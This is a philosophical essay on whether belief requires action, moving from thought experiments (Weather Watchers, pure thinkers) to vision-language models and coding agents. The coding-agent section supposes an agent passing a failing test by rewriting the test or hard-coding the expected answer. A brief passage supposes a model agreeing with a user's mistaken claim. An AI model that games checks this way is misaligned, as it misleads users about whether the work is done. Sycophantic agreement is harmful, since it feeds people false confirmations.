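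Perhaps a Watcher is at least disposed to *become* disposed to act. Strawson thinks this isn't the same as being disposed to act, but Milligan cites Michael Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998) as replying that the distinction is a quibble. Milligan answers that Gandhi would have tried to kill people if he had come to think murder desirable, yet it would be absurd to say that he was disposed to murder.

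Under Strawson's rule, a model that only wrote text would already have had to be an agent to be disposed to search the web before developers connected it to a search engine.

The best objection to the Watchers is that Strawson assumes what he needs to show. Something that could never harm anything isn't a poison, even if someone calls it one, and a strict dispositionalist will likewise say that a Watcher's "beliefs" aren't beliefs. Strawson instead defines a mental being as one that can have experiences, and he admits that here he is expounding an intuition rather than giving an argument.

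The objection is weaker because a Watcher's beliefs and other attitudes have different effects, though only inside the Watcher. A Watcher that expects rain concludes that the ground will soon be wet, and is surprised if the clouds blow over. One that hopes for rain is disappointed if they do, and one that is only daydreaming about rain is neither surprised nor disappointed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also suggests that some neurological injuries might remove people's dispositions to act, leaving them in the Watchers' position. If a woman heard thunder just before such an injury and stayed conscious, it would be odd to say that the injury had stopped her expecting rain. This supports Strawson against anyone who thinks that belief requires a *present* disposition to act. It doesn't show that a creature could have beliefs without ever having had such a disposition, a claim that rests only on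 Strawson's story.

Strawson ties desire to pleasure and displeasure. Roughley asks why we may imagine thinkers without action but not without feeling. His Disaffected Weather Watchers feel no pleasure in sunshine and no displeasure in rain, but they still set standards for the weather, as in "let it be sunny," and note whether it meets them. Roughley thinks this is the core of wanting.

He also thinks the capacity to believe can't be removed in the same way, because a creature can't want things to be a certain way without some conception of how things are. But he suggests that belief may not depend on wanting. If so, a creature could have beliefs without wanting anything, which would be a serious problem for Stalnaker, who defined belief and desire in terms of each other.

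### Pain that never shows

Hilary Putnam invented the super-spartans in the early 1960s to refute logical behaviorism, the view that talk about the mind can be translated into talk about behavior. They feel pain as badly as anyone, but they have learned not to wince, groan or sweat. They still mention their pain, in pleasant voices. His super-super-spartans don't even mention it. One of them may be thinking that she can't stand another minute of pain, and nobody talking to her could tell. Putnam concluded that no statement about behavior follows from the statement that someone is in pain.

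Schwitzgebel is a dispositionalist, but he isn't troubled by the super-super-spartans or the Watchers. Both still have dispositions to feel and to draw conclusions, which his account includes, and he says that without these we would have no reason to regard them as believers. Both also have familiar excuses for not behaving as we would expect. The super-super-spartans have a strong interest in hiding their pain, and the Watchers can't act.

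The excuse is more convincing for the super-super-spartans. If one of them stopped caring what her family thought, she would presumably groan like anyone else, so we can say she had the disposition all along. We can't say the same of a Watcher, because it would need a different body to act. But Schwitzgebel's account doesn't require a Watcher to have a hidden disposition to act, because no single disposition is necessary for belief and a Watcher has most of the others.

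Putnam's super-super-spartans are also less relevant to belief than they first seem. A woman who keeps her face still all day because she thinks a groan would disgrace her family is acting on a belief. The example shows that pain need not produce its usual behavior, but it doesn't describe a thinker that never acts.

### From the floating man to the pure thinker

Strawson's Watchers can't act, but they can see the sky. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2023) imagines a thinker that can't perceive either. He wanted to answer the argument that language models can't think because thinking requires senses and they have none.

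He starts from the floating man, a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina). The man comes into existence all at once, fully formed, in empty space. His eyes are covered, he feels no current of air, and his limbs are spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna was sure that the man would affirm his own existence, though not that of his limbs or anything outside him. Readers have usually taken this to show that the self is distinct from the body, but medieval philosophers also used it to argue that self-consciousness doesn't depend on the senses.

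The floating man still has working eyes and skin, and he may feel his own heartbeat. Chalmers therefore defines a *pure thinker* as a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything, including its own body, and has no mental imagery. He intends his argument to work equally well if the being also lacks the capacity for movement. By thinking he means judging and wondering, along with lasting states such as belief and desire. He doubts that a human pure thinker has ever existed, since a baby born with no senses would very probably never develop thought. His examples are artificial, such as a computer system that starts by judging that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

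Chalmers argues that such a being is possible as follows.

1. We can conceive of a pure thinker, at least at first sight.
2. What we can conceive of at first sight is possible, unless there is a defeater, which is a reason to think that we haven't really conceived of it or that it is impossible anyway.
3. There is no good defeater in this case.
4. So a pure thinker is possible.

The most important defeater would be a hidden essence. Before modern chemistry, people could imagine water without hydrogen, but such water was impossible because water is H₂O. Similarly, scientists might discover that all human thinking involves some underlying state that requires senses, and we might conclude that thinking is that state. The computer would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking." He replies that our idea of thinking is not so centered on humans, and that schminking would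 be nearly as good as thinking anyway.

The other defeaters he considers are theories of the mind, each with a strong version about *all* thought and a weak version about *some* thought. Only the strong versions would rule out pure thinkers. For example, the concept of red may consist partly of sensory experience, but this is much less plausible for the concept of two. Putnam's argument that people on different planets mean different liquids by "water" makes a good case that some thoughts depend on the thinker's surroundings, but Chalmers sees no similar argument about two plus two. He and Andy Clark have defended the view that tools such as notebooks can be part of a person's thinking. They argued for it by comparing a notebook with what goes on in the head, which assumes that some thinking needs no tools.

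Chalmers treats action the same way. The strong enactive thesis is that all thinking consists partly of processes that involve motor action. He allows that arithmetic may require *mental* action, but finds it much less plausible that arithmetic requires any capacity to move. He also cites recent research reviews that favor the weaker thesis. This is a short answer to a large body of work, and he says his arguments are far from conclusive. The reviews concern humans, who all grew up with bodies. If adults can do arithmetic without using the brain's motor systems, the strong thesis is false of them, but they may still have needed those systems to learn arithmetic.

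It is also hard to be sure that we have conceived of a pure thinker at all. Most people who try will probably imagine a voice in the dark saying "one plus one is two," but a voice is an auditory image, and a pure thinker has no images. Chalmers notices this problem in a novel about a computer that wakes up, and says we can easily remove the voice. We can certainly remove it from the description, but it is less clear what we are then imagining.

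A common proof that there are infinitely many primes gives us a better reason to take the pure thinker seriously. It begins by supposing that some finite list contains every prime. Take the list 2, 3 and 5. Multiplying these together and adding 1 gives 31, which none of the three divides, so the list is missing a prime. The same method works for any finite list of primes. To follow the proof, a thinker has to *suppose* that a list is complete without *believing* it. It drops the supposition when the contradiction appears, but it keeps its beliefs and uses them in later proofs. So even in a thinker that never acts, believing something differs from supposing it, and the difference shows in how the thinker reasons.

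A pure thinker could also be wrong. It might judge that 91 is prime, use this in further reasoning, and later find that 91 is 7 times 13. Davidson would ask what makes the later judgment a correction and not just another response. A natural answer is that the rules of multiplication make it a correction, and that these rules don't depend on a second person. Davidson would then ask what makes multiplication the rule that the thinker is following.

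### What a pure thinker could think about

Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could go well beyond arithmetic. It could think "I think, therefore I am," and have general concepts such as object, cause, law, chance and truth. It could use these to wonder whether other thinkers exist, or what causes its thoughts. If it could observe its own thinking, it might develop a small science to explain the patterns it found.

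The thinker could not fully have the concepts of red, loud or painful. Chalmers thinks the same is arguably true of walking, dancing and singing, because it would never have perceived a body doing these things. It might have a mathematical conception of space, as physicists do, but not the one we get from seeing a room. It could think about Barack Obama or water only by description, because it has no connection to either. Chalmers concludes that, in general, it could think about the structure of the outside world but not about what most things there are like.

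These limits suggest that action might contribute to the content of some beliefs. On Chalmers's account, a being that has never moved may not fully understand what walking is, and so may be unable to have quite the same beliefs about walking as we do. It would still believe, in the same sense as anyone else, that seven is prime.

### Adding text

Chalmers then imagines a *pure thinker/talker*, a pure thinker that can also understand and produce sentences. It receives words as a string of symbols, much as a language model does, rather than hearing or seeing them.

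Language greatly extends what a thinker/talker can think about. Chalmers thinks it could pick up Obama's name from sentences about him and so think about the man himself, much as Luke picked up "Peano" from an article. It could also learn history and science from people. It would know "red" as a color-blind person might, well enough to say that ripe tomatoes are red but without the full concept.

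The table compares the imagined beings with a text-only model.

| | Perception | Bodily movement | Disposition to act outwardly | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Watcher | Yes | No | No | None it could use with others |
| Super-super-spartan | Yes | Yes | Yes, but hides all signs of pain | Yes |
| Pure thinker | No | No | No | None it could use with others |
| Pure thinker/talker | Text only | No | Produces text | Yes |
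| Text-only model | Text only | No | Produces text | Fluent, but understanding disputed |

The Watcher and the pure thinker never act outwardly, so only they test whether belief requires outward action. The thinker/talker answers people's questions, which many dispositionalists would count as acting.

### Which theories survive

Watchers pose the biggest problem for Stalnaker's definitions. A Watcher isn't disposed to do anything that would satisfy a desire, so on his view it has neither beliefs nor desires. He could deny that Watchers are possible, or he could count mental acts as actions, which works well for some cases. Suppose a pure thinker wants to find a prime between 90 and 100 and settles on 91. Its choice would satisfy its desire if 91 were prime, so by his definition it believes that 91 is prime. Likewise, a Watcher that wants to predict the weather correctly and predicts rain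 can believe that it will rain. But by his definition the Watcher still can't hope for sun, because no mental act would tend to bring the sun out.

Interpretationists have to make a larger change, because a Watcher has no behavior to interpret. They could let an ideal interpreter observe the Watcher's surprise and inferences. But then they would have to explain why those inner events are evidence of belief, which is close to the question representationalists try to answer.

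These cases pose little difficulty for most representationalists. Moore and Botterill argue that the dispositions we associate with a belief are among its effects, and that a belief alone doesn't incline anyone to do anything in particular. They also point out that many beliefs, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St. Helena, have hardly any connection with most people's everyday desires. A Watcher's beliefs would all have as little effect on action as that one. But Dretske, who required a belief to be ready to guide what the organism does, would have to drop that condition or deny that Watchers believe anything.

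None of this weakens the evidential claim. Researchers could compare unresponsive patients' scans with those of healthy volunteers, but no Watcher has ever reported anything, so we would have no similar comparison. We might still find states in its brain that tracked the rain, change them, and see whether its other states changed in ways that made sense, as researchers did with Othello-GPT. That would give us some evidence about what its states represent, but it would be much harder to learn whether the Watcher felt anything, including surprise.

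### From the thinker/talker to GPT-3

Of the imagined beings, GPT-3 most resembles the thinker/talker. Both receive and produce only text, and any connection they have with Obama or water comes from other people's words. The important difference is that Chalmers describes the thinker/talker as thinking and understanding, whereas we don't know whether GPT-3 does either. He says he isn't claiming that language models are thinker/talkers.

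Chalmers's argument removes one reason for saying that language models can't think. The possibility of the thinker/talker shows that a lack of senses beyond text doesn't prevent thought, but it doesn't show that any actual language model thinks. Chalmers leaves other objections for separate treatment, including the claims that thought requires biology and that language models lack consciousness or any intention to communicate.

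Consciousness matters especially here because the imagined thinkers seem to rely on it. Chalmers pictures his pure thinkers as conscious, although he notes that they could exist without consciousness if a being without experience can think. Strawson is stricter and holds that nothing without consciousness has beliefs. On his view, a Watcher's inability to act doesn't matter because it has experiences, and if GPT-3 had none, it would believe nothing, whatever it could do. Schwitzgebel could excuse a language model for not going to the fridge because it has no body, as he does the Watchers. He would have more trouble excusing a lack of feeling, because the Watchers' dispositions to feel were part of his reason for counting them as believers.

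## Vision-language models: perception without movement

GPT-3 and Chalmers's imagined thinker/talker receive only words. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, could also take in pictures, and most leading models now do. Researchers call such systems vision-language models. A woman at work can send one a picture from her kitchen camera and ask whether she left the kettle on the stove. The model can answer from the picture, but it can't turn the camera or walk over to the stove. Pictures might make up for GPT-3's lack of contact with kettles if that was the only reason it lacked beliefs, but pictures alone won't help if the reason was that it couldn't act.

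### How an image enters a language model

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. In a common design, software shrinks the image to 224 pixels on each side and cuts it into square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This gives 196 patches, in 14 rows of 14, and each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The system turns each patch's numbers into a vector like the one that represents a word, and adds information about the patch's position in the image.

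The patch vectors then pass through a separate network, whose layers combine information from different patches. A final step converts them to the length that the language model uses for its tokens and places them in the sequence with the words of the question. The language model processes both together, so its numbers for "kettle" can include information from patches that show a kettle. The system still outputs text, and developers train it on images paired with captions or with questions and answers.

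A vision-language model receives every patch of an image at once, whereas a person looking at the same picture moves her eyes several times a second, mostly toward whatever interests her. The model can give some patches more weight than others, but someone else chose where the camera pointed. Some newer models can crop or enlarge part of an image, but that is already tool use.

### Dogs in photographs

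Davidson objected that the machine with a camera had no history with dogs. A vision-language model is much like that machine, except that its training included many photographs of dogs. It has never encountered a dog, but its use of the word "dog" can now be traced to actual dogs partly through photographs, and not only through what people have written.

That route matters because a photograph shows a dog even if the photographer never noticed it, whereas a caption mentions a dog only if somebody took the animal to be one. Pictures can also show a model how things are now. GPT-3 had information about kettles in general, but it could get information about a particular kettle only from what a user said. A vision-language model can have a state that depends on where the kettle is, which is close to what Stalnaker required for content. It can also make a mistake of its own, such as misidentifying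 a dark saucepan as the kettle. And it can pick out a coconut from a row of objects, which Bender and Koller's octopus couldn't do.

Chalmers asks why, if a vision-language model has sensory concepts or experiences, a text-only model with the same information would lack them. Image and text files are both strings of binary numbers, and a model processes them in similar ways. Someone could also write out an image's pixel values as text and give them to a text-only model. Chalmers leaves the question open but leans toward saying that the text-only model would be sensing too, in a way.

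At least for content, the format of the numbers probably matters less than where they came from. A text-only model given the pixel values of today's picture would have the same link to the kettle as a model given the image. GPT-3 lacked that link because people rarely type out the pixel values of their photographs.

### How much images help

Chalmers reports that models trained on millions of pictures as well as text did surprisingly little better than models trained on text alone. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without its image training on exams such as those for law school, and the two versions scored about the same on most of them. Chalmers also cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues showing that a model trained on text about colors arranges them in nearly the same pattern as a model trained on images of them, with orange, for instance, between red and yellow.

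He compares this with the case of Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows every physical fact about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees red for the first time, she has a new experience and perhaps gains a new concept. But if she was already a perfect reasoner, she may not be able to answer any new questions. In the same way, images might change a model's concepts without raising its exam scores, so the exams are a poor test of what images add to content.

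Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested concepts more directly. They took about 4,400 English words that thousands of people had rated on 18 features. Seven, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, weren't about a particular sense or movement. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about movements of body parts, such as the hands or torso. The researchers then had four models rate the same words. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images.

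For each model and feature, the researchers asked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows how often they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Kind of feature | Comparisons | Model agreed with people about as well as people did with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

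All six successes on sensory and motor features came from GPT-4. Its advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on features that people associate with sight, including touch and how easily something can be pictured. The strength of that association explained about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26 percent in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

This looks like an effect of images, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images. They also mention that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, did about as well as GPT-4, which they take to confirm that language models are weak on sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so its result also suggests that better training on text can produce much of the improvement they credit to images.

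The ratings also measure what the models say about human experience. When the researchers asked the models how far they experienced a word through the senses, the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers had to ask how far "human beings" experience it. A man blind from birth could correctly say that people experience rainbows mainly by sight, so a high score doesn't require any seeing. A low score on motor features might only mean that people seldom write about how they move their torsos. Xu and colleagues offer this explanation alongside the more interesting one, that concepts of movement depend on having moved. If the gap comes from what people leave out of their writing, training on a large collection of videos might close it without giving the model a body.

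Further experiments with 21 models show that asking for ratings can hide a difference between models and people. When the models listed properties of abstract concepts, they drew on experience very differently from people, but their ratings of the concepts on the relevant features were much closer to people's. So the models could largely recognize how a concept connects with experience, even though these connections didn't shape their lists the way they shape people's.

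### The kitten that walked and the kitten that rode

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on what an animal learns from seeing when it can't move itself. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put each pair in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and walked. Its partner rode at the other end of a bar in a gondola that moved and turned as the first kitten did. The two therefore saw much the same scenes, but only the walking kitten changed its view by its own steps.

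Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a platform between two sheets of glass. On one side, a patterned surface lay just under the glass, and on the other it lay far below, so it looked like a drop. The walkers stepped down on the shallow side every time. The riders chose the two sides about equally often. They also didn't stretch out their paws when someone lowered them toward a table, as kittens normally do. After two days of running freely in the light, the riders behaved normally.

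A follow-up experiment in 1970 made it less likely that riding had simply left the kittens timid or dull. Hein, Held and a colleague let kittens use one eye while they walked and the other while they rode. Later, the same kitten avoided the drop when it used the eye it had walked with, but not when it used the other.

In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues found that kittens could pass the test without having walked around in the light. Some of their restrained kittens watched toy cars race around a track, and these kittens learned to avoid the drop. Kittens that had as much light but nothing interesting to look at did not. Walk's team concluded that Held and Hein's riders had failed because they paid less attention. But the kittens watching the cars often moved their heads, so they weren't passive. Kittens apparently don't need to walk to learn to avoid a drop, though they may need some control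 over what they see.

These experiments tested whether sight guides an animal's steps, so they provide little evidence about whether the animal has beliefs. Nobody tested whether a rider expected milk from the person who fed it, and there is no reason to think it didn't. The kittens that walked with one eye uncovered and rode with the other are especially hard to describe in terms of belief. A kitten didn't gain or lose beliefs about drops when the experimenters switched which eye was covered. It could place its feet using the eye it had walked with, but not yet using the eye it had ridden with.

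A vision-language model resembles the rider kitten, since all its pictures come from cameras that others have moved. But the rider failed at placing its paws, and a model without a body can't fail in that way. The kitten experiment gives us a reason to expect that such a model would need practice before it could steer a body. It doesn't give us a reason to deny that the model believes the kettle is on the stove.

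### Does seeing require acting?

The philosopher Alva Noë thinks the riders lacked more than good footing. In *Précis of Action in Perception*, Noë (2006) argues that perceiving is something we do, and that touch is the best model for it. A blind man learns how the furniture in a room is arranged by tapping his way around. No single tap gives him the shape of a table. He perceives the table because he understands how the taps change as he moves. Noë thinks sight works the same way, since a thing looks larger as we approach it and shows other sides as we walk around it. He calls this understanding sensorimotor knowledge and holds that it partly constitutes perception. If he is right, a system that has never moved doesn't see anything, however many images it receives.

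Noë's evidence comes from people who have visual sensations but can't make sense of them, a condition he calls experiential blindness. When surgeons removed the cataracts of a man who had been blind for most of his life, he saw only a blur. He worked out that it must be the surgeon's face because a voice was coming from it. Kenneth Aizawa and Fred Adams have objected that such patients may simply have poor sensations, since their eyes and brains had gone without normal use for years. Gangopadhyay (2010), in *Experiential blindness revisited*, accepts that these objections expose limits in Noë's theory but still defends a close dependence between perception and action.

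Noë's better example is people with healthy eyes wearing goggles that bend the light. One of them described walls that suddenly slanted and a truck that bent as he watched it. The light reaching his eyes was sharp and carried as much information as before, but it no longer changed in the usual way when he moved his head. After he had adapted, taking the goggles off caused the same confusion. This is good evidence that people's vision relies on expectations about how their own movement changes what they see. But the man still saw a truck, though a bent one, so the example doesn't show that seeing is impossible without those expectations.

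Aizawa's other objection is that paralyzed people can perceive. The volunteers who took curare and similar drugs while awake made no movements, yet they still perceived what happened around them. If perceiving were a bodily action, they couldn't have done so. Noë replies that most paralyzed people can move their eyes and head, and that paralysis leaves their understanding of movement intact. He adds that an image fades if a device keeps it still on the retina, but he attributes this to tired receptors, and a camera's image of a still scene doesn't fade.

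Hickerson (2007), in *Knowing How to Possibly Act*, points out that Noë moves between different claims. Sometimes Noë says that people must actually move to perceive, and Aizawa's volunteers are strong evidence against this. At other times he requires only that a perceiver understand how things *would* look if she moved, and he accepts that someone "incapable of movement" could see a thing as being on her left. The volunteers' paralysis doesn't threaten this second claim, because they had moved all their lives. Hickerson also describes an even weaker view, that seeing a thing depends on how it would look from other places, whether or not the perceiver could go there.

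A vision-language model fails the first requirement. It may meet the weakest one, since training on pictures of kettles from all sides could teach it what the far side of this kettle looks like. The second is harder to judge, because Noë means practical knowledge, the kind a person shows by leaning over to see behind something. A model may be able to describe the view from the other side of the table without knowing how to move to see it.

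Even if Noë is right and such a model doesn't see, it could still have beliefs. He holds that perception depends on thought and bodily skill, but he doesn't claim that thought depends on perception, and he writes that blind creatures may be capable of thought. A model that received pictures without seeing anything could learn from them, much as a geologist learns about an earthquake from the line on a seismograph.

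### Learning from recordings

Another argument for action is based on how creatures learn. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, compare generative AI with the brain, which they also describe as predicting its sensory input. An animal has to predict the results of its own actions, and it continually tests those predictions by acting. They call AI systems that learn only from existing data passive, and argue that genuine understanding requires testing predictions by intervening. Kulveit, in *Bridging Predictive Minds*, similarly finds that language models lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects, but thinks they otherwise fit the same theory of the brain.

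Intervention helps a learner tell causes from coincidences. Suppose a street camera runs for 100 days, with rain on 30 of them. People put up umbrellas on 27 of the rainy days and on 7 of the dry ones, for shade. The pavement gets wet only when it rains, so it is wet on 27 of the 34 days with umbrellas (79 percent) and on 3 of the 66 days without them (about 5 percent). A learner that noticed only umbrellas and pavements might conclude that umbrellas make pavements wet. A child could find out at once that they don't by opening an umbrella on a dry day.

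But a learner with only the recordings could find this out too, provided the camera also shows the rain. On rainy days the pavement is wet with or without umbrellas, and on dry days it is dry with or without them. If people put up umbrellas every day, the chance of a wet pavement would be

(1 × 0.3) + (0 × 0.7) = 0.3,

which is just the chance of rain. So recorded data can carry causal information, and a passive learner can use it.

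The calculation assumes that rain leads people to put up umbrellas. The same 100 days would also fit if putting up umbrellas caused rain, but the answer would then be 79 percent. The counts alone can't rule this out, though the order of events might, if the video shows clouds gathering before anyone reaches for an umbrella. Recordings of somebody experimenting would be better still. Developers train models on text and video full of experiments, including chemists' descriptions of what happened when they added an acid and footage of toddlers pushing cups off tables. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained networks only on records of another agent's experiments. Afterward, the networks could work out causal relations they had never encountered, as long as they could carry out experiments of their own.

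Pezzulo and colleagues are therefore right that acting is a good way to learn, but passive learning isn't limited to coincidences. Understanding a thing also doesn't always require intervening on it, since astronomers understand stars without being able to move them. *Active inference goes to school*, which shares much of Pezzulo's approach, objects that the facts a language model recovers rest on human experience, though it doesn't rule out that a system without a body could understand something. A passive learner has to rely on the experiments that others happened to make and record. If no recording shows someone opening an umbrella on a dry day, the learner can't open one to see what happens. This limits what it can find out, but people also believe many things they have never tested.

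### What a picture tells the experimenter

Pictures also give researchers a new way to study what a model takes to be true. On Ngamba Island, experimenters could mislead a chimpanzee with a picture of an apple behind glass. Researchers can do much the same to a vision-language model by showing it a photograph of a wax apple and asking what would happen if someone bit into it. If the model describes juice and a crunch, then changes its answer when a second photograph shows a wick, it has revised that answer because of the second picture. With a text-only model, researchers would have to put the evidence into words.

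The chimpanzee's choice was informative mainly because the chimpanzee wanted apple, but we can infer no more about the model's wants from its answer than we could about GPT-3's. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a sheep on a misty hillside and writes, "That's my dog, isn't it?" If the model says yes, it may have mistaken the sheep for a dog, or it may just be agreeing with the user.

An animal unsure of what it saw would move closer. Ludwig's walker, who took a withered tree for a man, discovered her mistake by walking on, and an observer could have guessed from her path that she wanted to know who was there. The model gets a second look only if the user takes another photograph. It can generate a request for one, which might be a sign that it is uncertain and wants to find out. But the request is just more text, and a text-only model could have generated a request for the user to describe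 the animal in the photograph again.

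## Language models with tools

If a vision-language model outputs a request for a closer photograph of the sheep, the user has to take it. When a program connects the model to the camera, the request can trigger the camera and the new image goes back to the model without the user's help. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe such a system as a language model plus a "harness," which is another name for scaffolding. The harness is ordinary software that assembles the model's input text, looks for commands in its output, carries them out, and adds the results to the text before running the model again. They count a system as an agent only if it acts, observes the effects, and uses what it observes to adapt how it acts.

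Programming is a good place to look for belief in a language model with tools, because whether a program works doesn't depend on what the model has written about it.

### Repairing a failing test

Suppose a town library uses a small program to charge for late books. One of its tests, a short piece of code that compares the program's output with a known answer, has started to fail. In the test, a book due on February 28, 2024 comes back on March 1. The book is two days late because 2024 was a leap year, but the program counts one. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix this.

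The model outputs a command to open the file that calculates fees, and the scaffolding returns its contents. The file has a function that counts days from a list in which February always has 28. The model writes that the function ignores leap years, rewrites it and runs the test. The test fails as before. The model then searches the whole project for the function's name and finds a second copy in another file, which is the one the test uses. It makes the same change there, and the test passes.

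The first edit is a lot like the dog's barking at the oak. The edit would have worked if the test had used the function in the first file, so we can explain it by saying that the agent mistakenly thought the test used that function.

| Step | What it seems to show | Counterpart in the chimpanzee experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer asks for a repair | Goal | Chimpanzees like apple |
| The model rewrites the function in the first file | Action, and the belief that the test uses this function | Choosing a box |
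| The test fails as before | Correction by the world | The experimenter takes a stone out of the box |
| The model searches the project and edits the second copy | A revised belief | Switching boxes |

In one way this evidence is better than an animal's choice. The log contains every file and message that the model received during the task, and it also contains the model's stated diagnosis, which we can compare with what the model went on to do. (It doesn't show what the model learned in training.)

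The programmer asked for a repair, but the model's goal might only be to make the test pass. It could do that by changing the test to expect one day, or by adding a line to the program that returns 2 for exactly these two dates. An agent that took either shortcut might have the same beliefs about the code as an agent that repaired the function, but a different goal. We learn more about the goal if a shortcut is available and the agent doesn't take it.

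The search for a second copy might also be just a habit. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to think it needs to go out, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly skeptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably learned a habit. We can vary the coding agent's situation too, by making the test fail the second time with a message that the disk is full. An agent with a fixed routine would still look for another copy of the function, whereas one that took the message into account would try to free some space.

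### Which theories the agent satisfies

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language-model agents meet the conditions for belief on most theories. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident was a language model, GPT-3.5, with scaffolding and a short life story that included its goals. The scaffolding wrote everything a resident observed into a file called the memory stream. It then used the model to rate each memory's importance, draw general conclusions from the memories, and plan the resident's day. One resident, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the others, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into its plans.

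Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for a resident's belief is a sentence in its memory stream. A resident with such a sentence on file is disposed to talk and act as a believer would, as Stalnaker's kind of dispositionalism requires. An interpretationist would find it hard to make sense of the residents' conversations without mentioning the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also apply a test from Fodor, who believed in an inner language of thought. The test requires states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and mostly behave as our everyday generalizations about belief and desire lead us to expect. The sentences seem to pass, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that these agents' language of thought is English.

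Besides Schwitzgebel's account, which includes dispositions to feel, they name one other view that could exclude the agents, psychofunctionalism. It defines belief by the role it plays in the best scientific theory of *human* thinking, and a system built so differently from a person might have nothing that plays that role.

Storing a sentence under "memory" doesn't make it a belief. The sentences in a diary are also stored, and can be true or false, without being the diary's beliefs. Sentences in the memory stream are better candidates for beliefs because the scaffolding keeps feeding them to the model, and the resident's plans change when the sentences change. But in the library example, no file was set aside for beliefs, and the agent never wrote down that the test used the first file. If the agent believed this, the belief was in the model's activations or in its dispositions, as it would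 be in a person who had never thought to check.

Goldstein and Levinstein call coding agents striking new evidence about whether language models have dispositions to act. An interpretationist can naturally credit a coding agent with beliefs about the state of the code, a desire to give the user what she asked for, and an intention to carry out its current plan. Coding agents often write their plan as a list and then follow it, and their tasks take far more steps than the bargaining games that earlier researchers gave to chatbots. Even so, Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still an open question whether language models have the right dispositions.

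### What choices reveal about an agent's world

An agent that keeps succeeding at long tasks has probably learned something about how its surroundings work. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of this idea in *General agents contain world models*. A planner starts from a goal and a model of the world and works out what to do. Other methods start from what an agent does and how its world works, and infer its goal. Richens and colleagues added the remaining case by showing that an agent's goals and choices determine a model of its world. Engelmann's team made the same kind of inference informally when they used a chimpanzee's taste for apple and its choice of box to infer where it thought the apple was.

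By a world model they mean the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and what the agent does. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent has at least two actions to choose from.
- The agent sees the whole state of the environment, and it always makes the same choice when the history and the goal are the same.
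- For any goal that requires up to *n* subgoals in order, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have.

If *P* is the true probability of some transition, an observer can then estimate it from the agent's choices with

error ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

If an event has a probability of 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 with 51 subgoals and at most 0.01 with 5,001. If the agent has only half the best possible chance of success, the error with 51 subgoals is still at most 0.14. The estimates are much less useful for rare events. If *P* is 0.01, the error with 51 subgoals and δ = 0 can be 0.02, twice the probability itself.

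The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two tasks and finding the point at which it switches. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 percent of pushes, and the agent must push it ten times. If it first presses a blue button, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times. If it first presses a red button, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 6, red is better, with a 65 percent chance of success. When *r* is 7, blue is better, with a 62 percent chance. So as *r* increases, a perfect agent switches from red to blue at 7. Someone who saw only which button it pressed at each value of *r* could work out that the door opens on between about 65 and 74 percent of pushes. Using more pushes would narrow that range.

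Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. They also proved that no such method can work for agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent can choose perfectly just by knowing which action is best, so the probabilities can't be recovered from its choices.

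A coding agent violates several of the theorem's assumptions. It sees only the files it opens, and its choices are partly random because the model samples its tokens. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to cover both conditions. For agents that choose partly at random, the error bound is looser and δ has to be below one half. Cifuentes still assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't return to the state before the deletion. So neither theorem strictly covers the library example. They still give good reason to expect that any agent competent at many long tasks has information about how its environment responds, and that this information shapes what it does.

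### Why a recoverable model is not yet a belief

Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the agent's choices encode a world model. They haven't shown that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

An enormous table could list the best button to press for every goal and every history. It would meet the theorem's standard of competence, and an observer could recover the 70 percent figure for the door from it. But the observer would have to calculate that figure, because the table's entries are only buttons. Anyone who thinks a lookup table has no beliefs must therefore think a recoverable model isn't enough for belief.

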